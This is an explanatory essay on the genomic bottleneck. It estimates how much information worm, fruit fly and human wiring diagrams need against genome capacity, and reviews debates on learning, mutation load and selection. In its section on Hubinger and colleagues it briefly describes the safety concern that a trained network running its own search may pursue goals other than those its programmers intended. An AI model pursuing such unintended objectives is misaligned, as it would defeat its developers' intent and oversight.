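# The genomic bottleneck and the evolution of learning and planning

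## The argument from a small genome to a learning brain

The genomic bottleneck is the mismatch between the information a genome can carry and the information needed to list every connection in a brain. A genome is all the DNA an organism inherits, about three billion letters in humans. A human brain has around a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) estimated that the human genome is too small to hold a full wiring list by a factor of at least a million. The genome therefore holds rules for growing a brain instead of a list of its connections.

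Writers have drawn conflicting conclusions from this shortfall. Paul Ehrlich of Stanford University held that some 30,000 genes are too few to account for the brain's complexity, so genes cannot matter very much to the mind. A review of *The Birth of the Mind*, by the psychologist Gary Marcus, calls this the "gene shortage" view. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, uses the amount of genetic information behind the brain's architecture as a clue to whether intelligence has a simple recipe.

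A procedure for working out what to do may take less DNA to specify than a long list of inborn responses. If so, a shortage of DNA would have pushed evolution toward animals that learn and plan.

### Bits, behavior and optimizers

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A letter of DNA is one of four, so it carries at most two bits. The description length of an object is the number of bits in its shortest available specification. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the wiring rule "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which produces a grid of any size. A grid of a million neurons therefore has a tiny description length, whereas a million randomly connected neurons would need a list of every connection.

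A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Part of a mouse's policy is to take defensive action when a dark shape looms overhead. An innate repertoire is the set of behaviors an animal can perform without learning them in its lifetime, such as a spider's web-building. A learner is a system whose policy changes with its own experience, such as a fruit-eating animal that comes to know where the local groves are. A planner uses a model to compare the consequences of possible actions before it acts, as a chess program does when it looks several moves ahead. A system can plan without learning, as a chess program with fixed code does, or learn without necessarily planning, as a rat does when it avoids a food after one bout of sickness.

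The vocabulary of optimizers comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Useful behavior alone does not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a human designer searched for a design that would, but the cap itself runs no search.

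A base optimizer is a process that selects a system, such as natural selection or gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights in the direction that reduces its error. A mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*) is a system that a base optimizer has produced and that itself searches for good options. Hubinger and colleagues give the human brain as their biological example. Most organisms, including plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution has already selected. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* calls the two optimizers the "outer" and "inner" algorithms.

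Planners easily fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer because they search through plans, but it is less clear that learners do. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research where Hubinger and colleagues also posted their chapter, one reader objected that humans and networks trained to learn both learn reasonably well without doing "search". Another reader replied that their own child starts each new logic puzzle by trial and error, backtracks a lot, and only gradually comes to see solutions early. The first reader agreed that trying out moves in one's head looks like search when one knows the rules of the game, but thought that people usually lack such a good model and then need something else. So evidence that brains evolved to learn is not automatically evidence that they evolved to plan.

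### Five premises

Hubinger and colleagues compress the argument into a few sentences. At full length it has five premises.

1. **The genome is too small to list the brain's wiring.** This is a claim about quantities, and the answer can differ from one species to another.
2. **The shortage constrained evolution.** A limit can exist without mattering much. Genomes might have room to spare, or might grow whenever more room would help.
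3. **Good behavior has a shorter description as a learner or planner than as an innate repertoire.** The comparison has to hold the quality of the behavior fixed. A short procedure that leaves an animal helpless is no bargain.
4. **Evolution produced learners and planners for this reason.** Learning could save DNA and still have spread for some other reason, for example because surroundings changed too fast for inborn behavior to keep up.
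5. **Training by gradient descent does, or does not, face the same pressure.** Gradient descent sets a network's weights with no genome in between, so the argument carries over to trained networks only if something else in training favors short descriptions.

The fourth premise is the boldest because it concerns the actual history of brains. Khan and Venkatesan (2024) come close to asserting it in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*. They interpret the expansion of the human brain as a response to genomic bottlenecks that resulted in "highly trainable and adaptable" architectures, but their essay is conceptual and reports no new measurements.

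### Compression and the information funnel

Hubinger and colleagues were writing about AI safety. They wanted to know when training would produce a network that runs its own search, because such a network might search for something other than what its programmers intended. They used evolution as an illustration and warned that they did not expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny.

The first of the two relevant passages concerns the compression of complex policies. Some tasks require a very complex policy, but base optimizers generally favor learned algorithms of low complexity, so other things being equal they tend toward a compressed version of the policy. A mesa-optimizer is one way to compress it, because it exploits the general structure of the task instead of memorizing the correct output for every input. The base optimizer then has to encode only a way to search for the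 policy, not its details. If the mesa-optimizer can also find out at runtime which features of its surroundings matter, the base optimizer can leave out that information too.

They argue that the saving is largest when a task varies endlessly in its details but has a common structure. Go, chess and shogi have enormous numbers of board positions, yet a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well across all of them. A classifier that must reproduce random labels has no such structure to exploit. They suggest that variety is not strictly necessary, because with strong enough pressure for brevity, a base optimizer that only ever sees one long maze might still find a general maze-solver.

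Suppose an animal meets 1,000 kinds of situation and has eight possible actions in each. A table of the right actions takes three bits per situation, or 3,000 bits in all. A planner takes a fixed number of bits to encode its search procedure, its model of the world and its objective, and that number need not rise with each new situation. Past some number of situations, the planner takes fewer bits than the table. But a table is the most naive way to encode an innate repertoire. If the right actions follow a pattern, such as "flee from anything large that approaches", a few inborn rules may replace most of the entries, so the third premise also has to hold when the planner is compared with those rules.

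Learners and planners also save bits in different ways. A planner with a built-in model computes its policy, which takes time. A learner gets part of its policy from experience, which supplies the information missing from its genome, but it makes mistakes and needs time to become competent.

Hubinger and colleagues recognized that a penalty on description length should encourage the base optimizer to delegate the search, whereas a penalty on running time should encourage it to work out good heuristics in advance. They speculated that the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. A circuit has no loops, so it needs additional gates for every repetition of a search step, although the same search might be very short as a program. An animal that has to escape a predator in half a second faces a similar penalty on running time.

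The second passage introduces the information funnel. Gradient descent directly selects the values of a network's individual parameters, whereas natural selection selects strings of DNA, which produce the brain's detailed structure only indirectly, through development. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this indirectness implicitly creates pressure to compress the brain's structure, which "might favor the development of mesa-optimizers" because a mesa-optimizer is one way to compress a complex policy. The claim is hedged, and it depends on a substantive inference from a short description of wiring to a short description of behavior.

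They wrote that deep learning algorithms, by contrast, select weights directly, so "there is no such information funnel". They allowed for a possible exception in meta-learning over architectures, where an outer process learns how to design networks for many different problems. A funnel might appear there because the process has to find a single policy for creating architectures that can solve every problem it is given, rather than tailoring each network by hand.

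The lack of a funnel does not leave gradient descent indifferent to complexity. Hubinger and colleagues list other sources of a preference for simplicity:

- explicit penalties on a network's parameters, or design constraints such as shared weights;
- an implicit tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions to their training data even without a penalty;
- the finite size of the network, which limits how complex a function it can represent.

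The fifth premise therefore contains two separate issues, whether training has a funnel and whether it has enough pressure, from any source, toward short descriptions. The paper also doesn't attribute the evolution of human intelligence to the funnel alone. It argues that search is also useful because an animal may encounter many different environments.

### Zador's lesson from the same gap

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, argued that most animal behavior is encoded in the genome rather than learned through a clever algorithm. He was responding to the many researchers in artificial intelligence who supposed that young animals, because they manage with so few labeled examples, must have a powerful learning algorithm that engineers had yet to discover. A child who asked a question every second would need months to collect the ten million question-and-answer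 pairs used to train one image-understanding system.

Most of his evidence is about how soon animals become competent. A colt walks within hours and a spider hunts from birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups fostered by mothers of another species grow up to dig like their biological parents.

Zador also argued that natural selection can favor innate ability over learning. Suppose two species reach the same adult level of performance, but one is at 98% of that level at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to make up the difference. The first species outcompetes the other because more of its young survive that month and its generations are shorter. He added that where the world changes within a single lifetime, a mixture of instinct and learning may reach a higher adult level than instinct alone,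 and selection should then favor the mixture.

Zador described the genomic bottleneck as a regularizer, a constraint that prevents a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. He gave the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A curve with five adjustable parameters can pass through all four numbers and still predict 42 as the next one, while a straight line, which has fewer parameters, predicts 10. By analogy, a genome that cannot store every connection has to encode wiring patterns simple enough to reuse, and such patterns are more likely to work in circumstances that no ancestor met. Some animals have far larger genomes than humans do, which he took as a hint that limited capacity "might represent a feature rather than a bug".

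Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, later put even more emphasis on innate ability. They argued that under a wide range of conditions, evolution favors animals with as much innate ability as possible. The genomic bottleneck is also still interpreted as a regularizer. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a "regularizing effect" when a smaller artificial network generates the weights of a larger one.

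### How one fact supports both readings

The shortfall means that the genome does not list the brain's connections. There are two possible explanations for how they are specified instead. The wiring may be regular, in which case a modest set of rules can generate it all and its true description length is far below the length of the list. Or much of the detail may come from outside the genome, through the senses and the animal's own activity. Zador's account relies on regular wiring to explain what animals can do at birth. The argument for learners relies on outside information, and the argument for planners relies on computation that the brain performs when it needs an answer.

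Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, describe a process they call developmental compression, which accommodates both candidates. The genome can drop a cue it once had to encode when that cue comes instead from another part of the developing body or from the environment. For example, no gene specifies the route of each blood vessel; vessels grow in response to cells that signal a need for oxygen or nutrients. In the brain, on their account, the decoding of the genome's compressed code continues from the embryo through childhood and into later life, so growth before birth and learning after it are stages of one process.

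A learning rule is itself inborn, as is a search procedure that a brain has at birth, so the labels "innate" and "learned" can both apply to a genome's contents. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) counts both innate priors and the mechanisms of lifelong learning among the things the genome encodes. Zador wrote that the bottleneck may select for more generic rules of wiring and plasticity (the capacity of synapses to change with experience). One of his examples of a simple rule that yields an interesting brain is to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays it best, which describes an optimization process much like the one Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. In *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory news article about the 2024 work, Zador wonders whether the genome's limited capacity is what "makes us so smart".

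The remaining dispute is about degree. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay that strongly favors learning, holds that only the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate. The essay says its main difference from the rival view is over how much information about particular domains the genome specifies and how much the animal acquires in its lifetime. A spider's genome has to encode web-building in full, because the spider has no time to learn it. Whether a mammal's genome saved information by leaving more to experience, and whether that saving is why mammals learn as much as they do, depends on how much information each kind of behavior takes to encode.

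## Counting the information: worm, fruit fly and human

A genome's capacity is easy to calculate because each letter holds two bits. The number of bits in a wiring diagram depends on how it is written down, and the two obvious ways are a table and a list. A full table has a row and a column for every neuron and uses one bit for each possible connection, so N neurons take N² bits. A list records only the target neuron of each existing connection, which takes log₂N bits per connection. Most pairs of neurons in a large brain are not connected, so the list is much shorter than the table.

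### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Its genome has about 10⁸ base pairs, which can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits. Shuvaev and colleagues compare this with a full connection table, which has 302 × 302 = 91,204 entries, or about 9 × 10⁴ bits. The genome could hold this table more than 2,000 times. Recording the strength of each connection would multiply the table's size by a small factor.

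A list of the worm's synapses is slightly shorter still. Naming one of 302 neurons takes about 8.2 bits, so listing 7,000 synapses takes about 58,000 bits. The worm's genome has enough letters to hold this list, so in that sense the worm has no genomic bottleneck. Zador accepts this, and notes that worms of one inbred strain all have largely the same wiring, as they would if the genome held a lookup table.

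### The human

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, so it can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador assumes the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in total. Specifying which of the 10¹¹ neurons a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, so specifying all the connections takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. This is about 6 × 10⁵ times the genome's capacity, somewhat less than Zador's factor of a million. Shuvaev and colleagues count only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and estimate a gap of five to six orders of magnitude.

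The ratio also depends on how the connections are recorded. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) uses a full table of every possible connection in the human brain, which takes 10²² bits, more than a trillion times as many as the genome holds. Nearly all the entries are zeros, so a list of the actual connections is a fairer measure. The list still takes several hundred thousand times as many bits as the genome.

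### The fruit fly

Until recently nobody could do this calculation for an animal between these extremes. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped the whole brain of one adult female fruit fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. The brain contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Because automatic detection produces some false synapses, they count two neurons as connected only if at least five synapses run from one to the other, which gives 2,700,513 connections. Khan and Venkatesan put the fly's genome at about 165 million letter pairs, or 3.3 × 10⁸ bits.

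A full table of connections among the fruit fly's 139,255 neurons takes 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, about 60 times the genome's capacity. But Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, found that the chance of a connection between any two neurons is 0.000161, so here too the table is almost entirely zeros. Naming one neuron takes about 17.1 bits, so a list of the connections takes about 4.6 × 10⁷ bits, one seventh of the genome's capacity.

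| Animal | Genome capacity (bits) | Full table (bits) | List of connections (bits) | List divided by genome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁴ | 0.0003 |
| Fruit fly | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 0.14 |
| Human | 6 × 10⁹ | 10²² | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 600,000 |

The fly's result is less certain than the other two, because some of the weak connections left out of the count are real. According to Lin and colleagues, the connections that pass the threshold have 12.6 synapses on average, so they account for about 34 million of the 54.5 million mapped synapses. If each of the other 20 million joined a separate pair of neurons, which is an extreme assumption, the list would grow to about 4 × 10⁸ bits and slightly exceed the genome's capacity. The map also leaves out many of the brain's roughly 130 million synapses, because the mapmakers could not trace all of them to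 a neuron at both ends. The information needed to list the fly's connections therefore seems close to exceeding what its genome can hold.

### What the count leaves out

A genome can hold at most two bits per letter, and no genome reaches that maximum. The protein-coding parts of the roughly 20,000 human genes make up only one or two percent of human DNA. Other stretches control when and where genes are active, but much of the rest has no known function. Genes that help to wire the brain usually function in other organs too, so it is hard to say what share of a genome is "for" the brain.

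The worm's connection table would fit in its genome even if only one letter in 2,000 were available to store it. The fly's table would need about one letter in seven, which is a large share because the genome also has to encode wings, gut and eyes. The human genome is already far too small to hold such a table, and counting only part of it widens the gap.

The calculations give the information needed to specify an arbitrary wiring diagram, but real brains have many regularities that could shorten the description. In the fly, over 71% of connections join neurons within 50 microns of each other, although such pairs make up less than 3% of all pairs. Lin and colleagues also found far more two-way connections than chance would produce, even after allowing for distance.

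Limiting neurons to nearby targets shortens the list of connections only a little, because each connection still needs its own entry. If a fly neuron could choose its targets only from the nearest 3% of neurons, identifying each target would take about 12 bits instead of 17. If each human neuron chose only among 10,000 neighbors, each synapse would take about 13 bits instead of 37, and the list would still exceed the genome's capacity by a factor of roughly 200,000.

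Repetition saves much more, because one entry can describe many connections. Dorkenwald and colleagues report more than 8,400 types of neuron in the fly. A full table of which types connect to which would take about 7 × 10⁷ bits, some 275 times less than the full table of individual neurons. It would not specify which member of one type connects to which member of another, so the genome would need further rules for that or would have to leave it unspecified.

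Some details of an adult brain come from chance and experience rather than inheritance. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares the complete fly map with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. The number of neurons of each type and the strong connections were largely the same, but connection strengths varied surprisingly widely. The most common type of neuron in the mushroom body, which flies need to learn about odors, was almost twice as numerous in one brain as in the other. Some of the wiring there is close to random. A genome does not have to encode details that differ from one fly to the next, so a list based on an adult brain overstates what the genome has to supply.

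The estimate also errs in the other direction, by leaving information out. Zador's 37 bits per synapse specify where a connection goes but not how strong it is. The review *Connectomes* adds that a synapse count does not show whether a connection excites or inhibits its target, and that even a correctly labeled diagram omits the brain's chemical state and how its synapses change. An animal that learns must also inherit the mechanisms that change its synapses.

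These corrections are unlikely to reverse the result for the worm or the human. The first premise, that the genome is too small to list the brain's wiring, holds by a wide margin for humans but fails for worms. For flies, it depends on how many weak connections are real and how much of the genome is available to encode wiring.

### Three ways to fill the gap

Regular wiring and learning are two ways to fill the gap, and random variation is a third.

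A genome can use one rule many times. Neurons carry molecular markers on their surfaces, and growing fibers use these markers to find their targets. Ten markers, each present or absent, give 1,024 distinct labels, and a short rule about which labels attract each other can wire any number of cells. Much of the mammalian cortex may consist of copies of one basic circuit; Zador notes that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring. *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) takes the small size of the genome as primary evidence that some compact description of the brain's wiring must exist, and looks for one in data from a mouse's visual cortex.

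Compact descriptions may leave out important information. *Brain wiring economics, network organisation and population-level genomics* models the links between regions of the human brain with two parameters, but notes that such models fail to reproduce where the links lie unless they start from a seed network, which also takes information to describe. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that repeated modules cannot directly encode specialized knowledge, such as a rat's inborn fear of the smell of foxes.

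Alternatively, a genome can specify the odds of a connection and leave the outcome to chance. Lachi, Huang and colleagues modeled this in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*. They sorted the neurons of an artificial network into types. For each pair of types, a model genome stored the average and spread of the connection strengths, and the program drew each connection at random from that distribution. Two layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million possible connections between them, but with 64 types in each layer, the genome needs only 4,096 averages and 4,096 spreads.

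The first tests had the networks recognize images, with no training after the random draw. Random wiring did better than a rival model with fixed rules when the genome was much smaller than the network, but worse when it was only slightly smaller. In a second set of tests, the networks controlled simulated walking bodies. Performance declined slowly as the number of types fell, then dropped sharply at around 16, which suggests that networks need a minimum of inherited structure that chance cannot replace.

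Lachi and colleagues drew 100 networks from a single genome and found that some walked far better than others. Networks that controlled a normal body well also tended to do well with longer legs (a correlation of 0.64). For a four-legged robot, however, skill on stairs had no significant correlation with skill on rough ground, so one genome had produced networks suited to different terrain. In a changeable environment, this variation could improve the odds that at least some offspring survive.

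The 100 networks also did better on average than a single network in which every connection had its average strength. Lachi and colleagues explain this mathematically as a result of training by gradient descent on randomly drawn networks. They say that evolution does not work like that, so the result shows that random wiring can be useful but not how much animals gain from it. There is some evidence that random variation during development affects real animals. Nine-banded armadillos are born as genetically identical quadruplets, and small random differences in gene activity early in development leave lasting differences between them. In fruit flies, random variation in the wiring of one group of neurons contributes to differences in how individuals orient toward objects.

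Random variation fills the gap because a short set of instructions can produce brains that each take a lot of information to describe. This variation contains no information about where food is or what a predator looks like, though. Natural selection can keep the genomes whose random variation turns out well, but an individual that needs facts about its own surroundings has to get them through its senses.

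The rat brain's map of space shows how learning combines with inherited rules. Certain neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, become active when the animal is in a particular place. Zador reports that such a map appears the first time rat pups explore an open space outside the nest, so the tendency to form one is innate. The map's content is learned, and it changes whenever the rat enters a new environment. The genome therefore has to encode the ability to form a map, but not the layout of any particular burrow.

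Experience could hardly fill the whole gap between the human genome and the brain's wiring. If it had to supply 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits over thirty years, or about a billion seconds, the brain would have to store nearly four million bits every second, even during sleep. Regular wiring and chance probably account for much of the list of connections, which leaves learning with a smaller share that the calculation cannot determine.

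### Why the size of the gap does not decide between them

The shortfall is equally good evidence for all three explanations, so *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* can infer compact rules, while Lachi and colleagues infer chance and Khan and Venkatesan infer learning from roughly the same numbers. Researchers have to intervene in development or compare individuals to tell these explanations apart.

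One way to distinguish innate abilities from learned ones is to remove experience. Lachi and colleagues cite work on fish in which researchers blocked all neural activity during development. When activity returned, the fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw, so learning cannot have produced those abilities. Comparing genetically identical animals shows how much the genome leaves unspecified, although experience and chance can both cause the differences between them.

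Another approach is to randomize the wiring and measure how much performance drops. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) builds a model of fly vision from the measured connections and the geometry of the eye. The wiring alone gives the model several visual abilities. Randomized versions with the same total length of wiring and the same mix of short and long connections perform slightly worse than the real diagram on every task. For these tasks, a genome that specified only such general statistics would get most of the benefit of the exact wiring.

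### Learning without a shortage

Worms can learn, so a shortage of DNA is not necessary for learning to evolve. In 2005 Yun Zhang, Hang Lu and Cornelia Bargmann let worms feed on a strain of bacteria that makes them ill. When these worms then chose between the smell of that strain and the smell of harmless bacteria, they avoided the harmful strain more than worms that had eaten only harmless food.

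Fruit flies learn about smells too. In 1974 William Quinn, William Harris and Seymour Benzer exposed groups of flies to two odors in turn and gave the flies electric shocks with only one. When the flies later met both odors without shocks, they tended to avoid the one that had come with the shocks. They did this whichever odor the experimenters had chosen, so a fixed inborn preference could not explain the result.

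The worm is the stronger counterexample because its genome has so much spare capacity. Khan and Venkatesan nevertheless present it as a direct illustration of the genomic bottleneck, arguing that its genome encodes rules of development instead of explicit connections. The genome may encode such rules, but a lack of capacity cannot be the reason. A more likely reason that worms learn is that the bacteria a worm would meet could not be predicted from those its ancestors met.

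A weaker version of the argument could still hold. Worms and flies learn a few kinds of association, while mammals learn a great deal, so a shortage of DNA might affect how much animals learn even if it does not explain why they learn at all. Khan and Venkatesan similarly predict that species under stronger genomic constraint will show more plasticity after birth, because learning has to make up for what the genome cannot specify.

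They posted the essay as a preprint in 2024 under another title and have since substantially rewritten it. The current version gives no sign of peer review. It does not test the prediction. It lists neuron count, genome size, body size, parental care, lifespan and number of eggs for nine small species, but no measure of plasticity, and they concede that the data establish no causal link.

A crude way to test the prediction is to divide each animal's number of neurons in the table by the number of letter pairs in its genome, as an index of constraint. The honey bee has the highest value, with about 960,000 neurons and 250 million letter pairs, and it is a good learner, as predicted. The fruit fly and the house fly each have about 100,000 neurons, but the table gives the house fly a genome about nine times as large, so by this index fruit flies should depend on learning much more than house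 flies do. Khan and Venkatesan offer no evidence on that comparison. The index may also mean very little, because much of the difference in genome size may be DNA with no role in the brain.

Several other factors could produce the predicted pattern even if the genome's size had no influence:

- **Brain size.** More neurons widen the gap between genome and wiring, but they also give an animal more capacity to store what it learns.
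- **Lifespan.** An animal that lives for years has longer to benefit from what it learned when young.
- **Parental care.** Young animals can afford to be incompetent for a while if adults feed and protect them. Honey bees raise their young in a colony, whereas most of the other species in the table leave their eggs to hatch alone.

Khan and Venkatesan themselves mention lifespan, body size and energy needs. Genome size also has side effects. *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus* notes that amphibians with larger genomes have larger neuron cell bodies, which might alter how a brain works whatever the extra DNA encodes. Three of the nine species in the table are closely related beetles, so they hardly count as three independent cases. A fair test would give the same learning task to species with similar brains, lifespans and parental care but different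 amounts of functional DNA.

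## Which limit on the genome matters

Species with more functional DNA would need to learn less only if a shortage of DNA is what limits inherited knowledge. Other obstacles could also limit it. In 2021, AI risk writers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky published a conversation about how difficult advanced AI would be to control. Ngo compared humans with neural networks and said that the genomic bottleneck forces each person to rediscover what their parents knew about the world. He argued that individual humans would have been much worse at novel tasks if the bottleneck had been looser.

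Yudkowsky thought this was basically true, but John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, did not. The discussion that followed showed that people meant different things by "bottleneck", and Ngo eventually separated four possible reasons why children do not inherit more skills and knowledge:

- Large genomes are costly.
- Knowledge that parents gain during their lives has no way into the genome.
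- The genome has no easy way to put knowledge into a child's brain, because it shapes the brain only through development.
- Inheriting more would not be very useful.

Ngo said he had meant a combination of the first three, although he agreed with Wentworth that cost was probably not the main one. He would count his claim as false if the main reason turned out to be that inheriting more would not help.

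The argument that a small genome favors a learning brain depends on which of these limits applies. If fitness falls as the genome gets longer, selection favors short descriptions. The other obstacles might favor learning even if extra DNA did not reduce fitness.

### Junk DNA and the price of a letter

Wentworth objected that most of the genome is junk. If animals could have gained by passing more information to their young, some of that junk DNA should already have evolved to carry it. He took this as strong evidence that genome size is not a tight constraint.

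Differences between species support him. Zador notes that the human genome is about average in size for a mammal, while the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times larger. A human genome of that size could hold about 30 gigabytes. That would still be some 15,000 times too small to list the connections of a human brain, but an innate repertoire does not require a complete list, and 30 gigabytes would hold a great many wiring rules.

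One commenter replied that a large genome places two demands on an organism. Cells use energy and materials to copy DNA whenever they divide, but the abundance of junk DNA suggests that copying takes little of either. The genome also has to be maintained, because mutations damage functional DNA and natural selection has to remove the damaged copies. Junk DNA needs no such maintenance because mutations in it don't matter. So we can't use junk DNA or the lungfish to judge how hard it would be to keep more *functional* DNA in working order.

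Wentworth accepted that a stretch of DNA has to improve survival or reproduction enough to offset its own mutations if it is to be maintained. But Wentworth thought the required improvement per stretch is the same whether the animal has a hundred such stretches or a hundred thousand.

The advantage an inborn behavior needs to persist despite mutation is easy to estimate. According to Harvard Medical School's *Natural Selection Against Disease-Causing Mutations in Humans is Ongoing*, a newborn has about 70 mutations that neither parent had. The newborn inherits about six billion letters, three billion from each parent, so the chance of a new mutation is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per letter. Suppose an inborn behavior takes 10,000 letters to encode and a change to any of them ruins it. About one copy in 8,500 would then fail in each generation. Selection could preserve the behavior if its carriers had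 a little over 0.012% more surviving offspring, which is a very small advantage for a behavior like recognizing a predator.

Fine details are harder to preserve. In a population with 10,000 breeding members, chance largely determines the fate of any mutation that changes the number of surviving offspring by less than about 0.005%. Selection would hardly act on a mutation that made an inborn skill very slightly clumsier, so many such mutations could accumulate. The difficulty of maintaining genetic information against mutation therefore seems to limit the precision of inherited behavior more than the number of useful behaviors.

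### The mutation budget

Using a fixed penalty means assuming that selection can act on each stretch of DNA separately. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the whole genome has to share a limited amount of selection.

Suppose a population stays the same size and has n children for every one that survives to reproduce. Picking one child out of n takes log₂(n) bits, so selection supplies at most log₂(n) bits per generation to correct errors. Mutation destroys information at a rate equal to the number of functional letters times the bits in each times the mutation rate. If the loss exceeds log₂(n), the genome deteriorates.

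Yudkowsky had published an earlier form of this estimate in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, the survival rate is one in eight, which gives three bits per generation. He understood that the argument went back to work by the geneticist Motoo Kimura in the 1950s, but he derived the limit of 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA himself.

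With human mutation rates, the budget looks extremely tight. If every letter mattered, 70 new mutations at two bits each would destroy 140 bits per generation, and selection would replace three. That would correct one and a half mutations per child, so only about 2% of the genome, or 64 million letters, could be functional. Those letters hold 16 megabytes, fairly close to Yudkowsky's figure. But about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins, so almost nothing would be left for the stretches that control when genes are active. If a tenth of the genome were functional, seven of the 70 mutations would fall in it and destroy 14 bits. To replace those bits, parents would need 2¹⁴, or more than 16,000, children for each survivor.

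A budget this tight would strongly support the compression argument, because selection would directly favor shorter encodings. A species could add a new inborn behavior only by reducing its mutation rate, giving up something else, or encoding what it already had in fewer letters.

However, the estimate is wrong for species that reproduce sexually. When a computer simulation contradicted the 25-megabyte limit, Yudkowsky suggested that the simulation might have a bug or unrealistic assumptions. He also asked why humans have fewer than 25,000 genes if all three billion letters could carry meaning. But the flaw seems to be in his calculation, which assumed that each death removes only one harmful mutation. Individuals with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, so a single death can remove several.

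Sex makes this much more effective. According to Quanta Magazine, a population can get rid of many dangerous mutations at once if sexual shuffling happens to bring them together in one individual. That individual may be a sperm cell, so some of the selection can happen before conception.

The physicist David MacKay used a simple model to work out how much sex speeds up evolution. In the model, a genome has G letters, each either favorable or not, and an animal's fitness is its number of favorable letters. Parents produce twice as many children as can survive, and the fitter half survive. Without sex, the population gains about one favorable letter per generation. With sex, it can gain a number proportional to the square root of G.

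The square root comes from the standard deviation. If a genome has 100 million letters, each with an even chance of being favorable, individuals have 50 million favorable letters on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. The fitter half of the population averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so selection raises the average by around 4,000 letters in one generation. The survivors' children inherit new combinations of these letters, which creates new differences for selection to act on. Choosing the fitter half still takes only one bit per child, but it slightly shifts the odds at all 100 million positions. The budget wrongly assumed that one bit of selection could repair only half a letter.

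In the same model, ignoring constant factors, a species with a genome of G letters can tolerate a mutation rate per letter of at most 1/G without sex and 1/√G with it. For three billion letters, these limits are about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. The human rate is some 35 times higher than the limit without sex and about 1,500 times lower than the limit with it. By this standard humans could keep their entire genome functional, but only because they reproduce sexually.

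A sexual species can also store information in letters that selection controls only weakly. A two-state letter that is in its favorable state in 60% of individuals carries 0.03 bits, but a million such letters carry about 29,000 bits. In models that treat selective breeding as a communication channel from the environment to the genome, sexual populations can store the most information in very long genomes made of these weakly controlled letters. Error-correcting codes similarly spread a message over more symbols than it needs so that it survives some damage.

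These models use deliberately optimistic assumptions. In nature the fitter half does not reliably survive, because many animals die through bad luck, and the effects of mutations do not simply add up. The real limit must therefore be lower than the models suggest, but nobody in the debate established how much lower. The human genome might still be under some pressure to limit its number of functional letters, though the simple budget does not show this.

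### How knowledge gets into a genome

Even a genome with unlimited space would not contain what an animal's parents learned, because animals cannot translate their experience into DNA for their offspring. When a rat learns to avoid a poisonous food, the synapses in its brain change, but its eggs or sperm carry the same genes as before. One commenter thought that this inability to pass on learning, rather than the genome's size or its indirect influence on the mind, was all that mattered about the bottleneck.

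The genome acquires information about the world through selection. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. He argues that it succeeds because it draws on the lives of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Each life contributes very little, however, because an animal may learn thousands of facts but influences later genomes only through the number of descendants it leaves.

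Natural selection is also slow. If a mutation gives its carriers 1% more surviving offspring, it takes roughly 2,000 generations to spread through a population of 10,000. For humans that is about 50,000 years, not counting the time before the mutation occurs. Anything that changes faster, such as the location of this year's water holes, will be out of date before selection can encode it in the genome.

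The speed of evolution cannot be the only obstacle. One commenter asked whether anyone thought good flint-knapping technique, the skill of shaping stone tools, could be encoded genetically. People and their ancestors have made stone tools for more than two million years, long enough for many useful mutations to spread one after another, yet nobody is born knowing how to strike a flake from a stone. Either the skill is difficult to encode in DNA or there was little to gain from encoding it, perhaps because children could learn it from adults.

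### Why a genome cannot point to a concept

Some participants thought the real bottleneck was the indirect route from DNA to the mind. On this view, the genome can make a child more interested in people but cannot build in the rules of addition. Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, developed the idea in detail in a 2022 essay.

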